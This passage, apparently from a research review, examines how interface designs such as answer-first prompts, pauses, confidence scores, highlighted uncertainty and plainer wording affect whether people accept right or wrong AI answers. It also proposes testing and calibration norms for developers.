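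None of the answers was wrong, so the trial can't show whether the reminder helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers report better "trust calibration", but their index is only the intention to rely minus the intention to check, both on standardised scales. It would improve just as much if people became needlessly suspicious of good answers. Some of the source labels, such as "authoritative source A", did not refer to a real source. The researchers kept them generic to avoid implying that anyone had verified the answer, but in a real product such labels could mislead people who never open them.

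In Liao and Sundar's experiment, compulsory check buttons lowered trust in false health advice. Such buttons don't rely on users choosing to check, but the check must be reliable and takes every user a few seconds.

### Answering first and pausing

Hospitals and airlines have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. Researchers call these steps *cognitive forcing functions*. With an AI assistant, they usually require people to commit to their own answer before seeing the assistant's, or to respond to a question before accepting its work.

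The best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, note that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made people defer to the machine more.

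Answering before seeing an AI's suggestion doesn't stop people from abandoning right answers. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. They gave up 94 of their 203 right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right. They were therefore about as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Their overall accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%, although the AI was right 77.5% of the time. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse if they had seen the suggestion before answering.

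The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also answered first. The results suggest that people need to see whether an adviser's answers turn out to be right before they can tell a good adviser from a bad one.

Ghosh and colleagues tested pauses in longer tasks. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews, each with an AI's plan and finished draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

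People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the "what if" question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed". Workload was about the same in all four groups. Participants still found the "what if" question more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking users might have picked the worse one.

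In a second analysis, which adjusted for individual differences, looking for assumptions was associated with significantly *less* accurate feedback than no prompt, and the four groups ranked in exactly the opposite order. Tasks with errors were also associated with more accurate feedback, although the simple averages show the reverse. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in this analysis. If so, it would be good evidence that the prompt helped, but as published the two analyses conflict.

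Some of the mixed results may be due to how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. If effort is the reason, a pause before a drug dose would help most if the screen also showed the relevant line of the official leaflet.

### Confidence scores and highlighted doubts

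An interface can also show how confident the model is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested three ways of doing this with 192 Americans, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw red highlighting on the words the model was least sure of. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

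| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

No display improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The single score had the lowest figure on this measure, but the differences were not statistically significant. Highlighted words made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. People who saw a score for each step opened fewer links and searched the web for about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information. They may have taken the scores to mean that the answers had already been checked.

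These displays can be no more reliable than the numbers they are based on. The scores for answers and steps came from prompting the model to rate its confidence, and models often give high ratings when they are wrong. The highlighting was based on the probability the model assigned to each word, which is not the probability that a statement is true. A model might divide the probability between "large" and "big" but assign a high probability to a false date.

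Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It labels half of its answers 95% certain and the other half 45%, and both labels are accurate. Someone who accepts only the first half accepts 475 of the 700 right answers (68%) and 25 of the 300 wrong ones (8%), so her discrimination, the difference between those two rates, is 60 points. If the model labelled every answer 95%, she would accept them all and her discrimination would be zero. It would also be zero if every label were 70%, even though that label is perfectly calibrated. To help users judge accuracy, labels have to be accurate on average and also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

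Good confidence scores are possible for some tasks. Jain and colleagues' assistant judged each sentence 50 times and used the share of verdicts that agreed as its confidence, which was fairly well calibrated. The researchers accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. This method was right 89.3% of the time, or 91.3% when the people also saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. A chatbot could use its confidence to decide when to ask for a human check, although making 50 attempts at every answer would take a lot of computing.

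Showing the same kind of score to people is riskier. When Jain and colleagues' assistant was wrong about the sentences it was least confident on, people who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than people who had no help. In Chen, Luo and Sra's study, by contrast, participants became significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's confidence beside their own, while questions from the AI made no significant difference. But only 18 people tested each design, and the paper labels some designs inconsistently.

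Offering alternatives can also leave people relying on wrong suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

### Less human-like wording

Some researchers want assistants to sound less like people. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured how human-like a text sounds by comparing how likely it is to follow "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is to follow "It said". The Oxford researchers measured warmth in a similar way. "Hello!" gets a high score and computer code a low one. Cheng and colleagues then trained a model to prefer lower-scoring responses, which made its tone less human-like without reducing its measured performance.

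Across more than 400,000 examples from five collections of preference and usage data, people tended to prefer the less human-like response. Some found phrases such as "happy to help" wordy, and phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" misleading. This suggests that assistants can use plainer wording by default without losing users. But these data can't show whether plainer wording helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

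The best evidence on neutral wording is the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers than with warm wording, but probably fewer right ones too. A neutral default could also help keep the model itself accurate, as the Oxford experiments suggest.

Users might miss the human-like style. In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76.2% of participants in the first experiment said they would like future AI to be more human-like than the chatbot they had just used. This seems to conflict with the preference data, possibly because people want a livelier partner for a chat about food and a plainer answer to a factual question. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues report that human-like chatbots gave people a sense of collaboration, even when they thought of the chatbot mainly as a tool. They recommend keeping some human-like qualities while making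 the system's "bot-ness" explicit.

That compromise also has a drawback. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people liked chatbots less, and trusted their competence less, when the chatbots mentioned being an AI. Claiming a relationship with the user had the same effects, so companies have little reason to make chatbots do that instead.

### Proposed norms for developers

Companies could test a design before release by showing people a mix of right and deliberately wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues propose controlled studies with planted errors, along with graphs of how often people rely on answers at each level of accuracy. Some of them work at OpenAI, Apple and the UK AI Security Institute, but the proposal does not commit those organisations. Researchers at technology companies already use similar methods. Ghosh and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, planted errors in plans,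 and researchers at Google DeepMind reported accuracy separately for right and wrong verdicts. Both experiments tested research prototypes, and neither was a requirement for releasing a product.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes, and a company could choose obvious ones to get a good result. Using a random sample of the model's real errors would reduce this problem. Giving ordinary users false medical answers without their knowledge would be wrong, so the tests need volunteers who learn the truth afterwards. Volunteers may also be more alert than people using an assistant at home.

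A second norm would be to publish how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Neither rate alone can show whether they do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of how well people work with AI must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A test that measured only error-catching would give a perfect score to someone who rejected everything.

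The two rates could still be misleading without the model's error rate. Suppose one assistant is wrong 20% of the time and users accept 45% of its errors. Another is wrong 5% of the time and users accept 70% of its errors. The second looks worse on overreliance, but its users accept 35 errors per 1,000 answers, while the first assistant's users accept 90. Companies would also need to use the same questions and similar participants, since people accept more errors on subjects they don't know. For personal advice with no agreed right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring whether users achieved their goals, which could take weeks.

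The third norm is to tie the confidence an assistant expresses to its measured accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing training rewards to account for unwarranted certainty. One standard method penalises a model by the square of the difference between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average penalty is lowest when stated confidence matches accuracy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if it claims 70% confidence and 0.27 if it claims 95%.

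Calibration can be measured only on questions with known answers, and a model that is well calibrated on those may be overconfident elsewhere. Voters on LMArena also preferred neutral responses to tentative ones, so a company that was alone in having its assistant express doubt might lose users to a competitor whose assistant never did.

Ibrahim and colleagues also answer three more general objections. The first is that there is little evidence of harm outside the laboratory. They reply that this is partly because nobody has good methods for measuring overreliance in everyday use, which is a good reason to start measuring but leaves the size of the problem unknown. The second is that the problem should disappear as models improve. They argue that the remaining errors will be harder to notice, which is plausible, although users could still accept fewer errors in total. The third is that the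 solution lies in regulation and education. They agree that both are necessary but point out that regulators can't enforce a limit on overreliance without a way to measure it.
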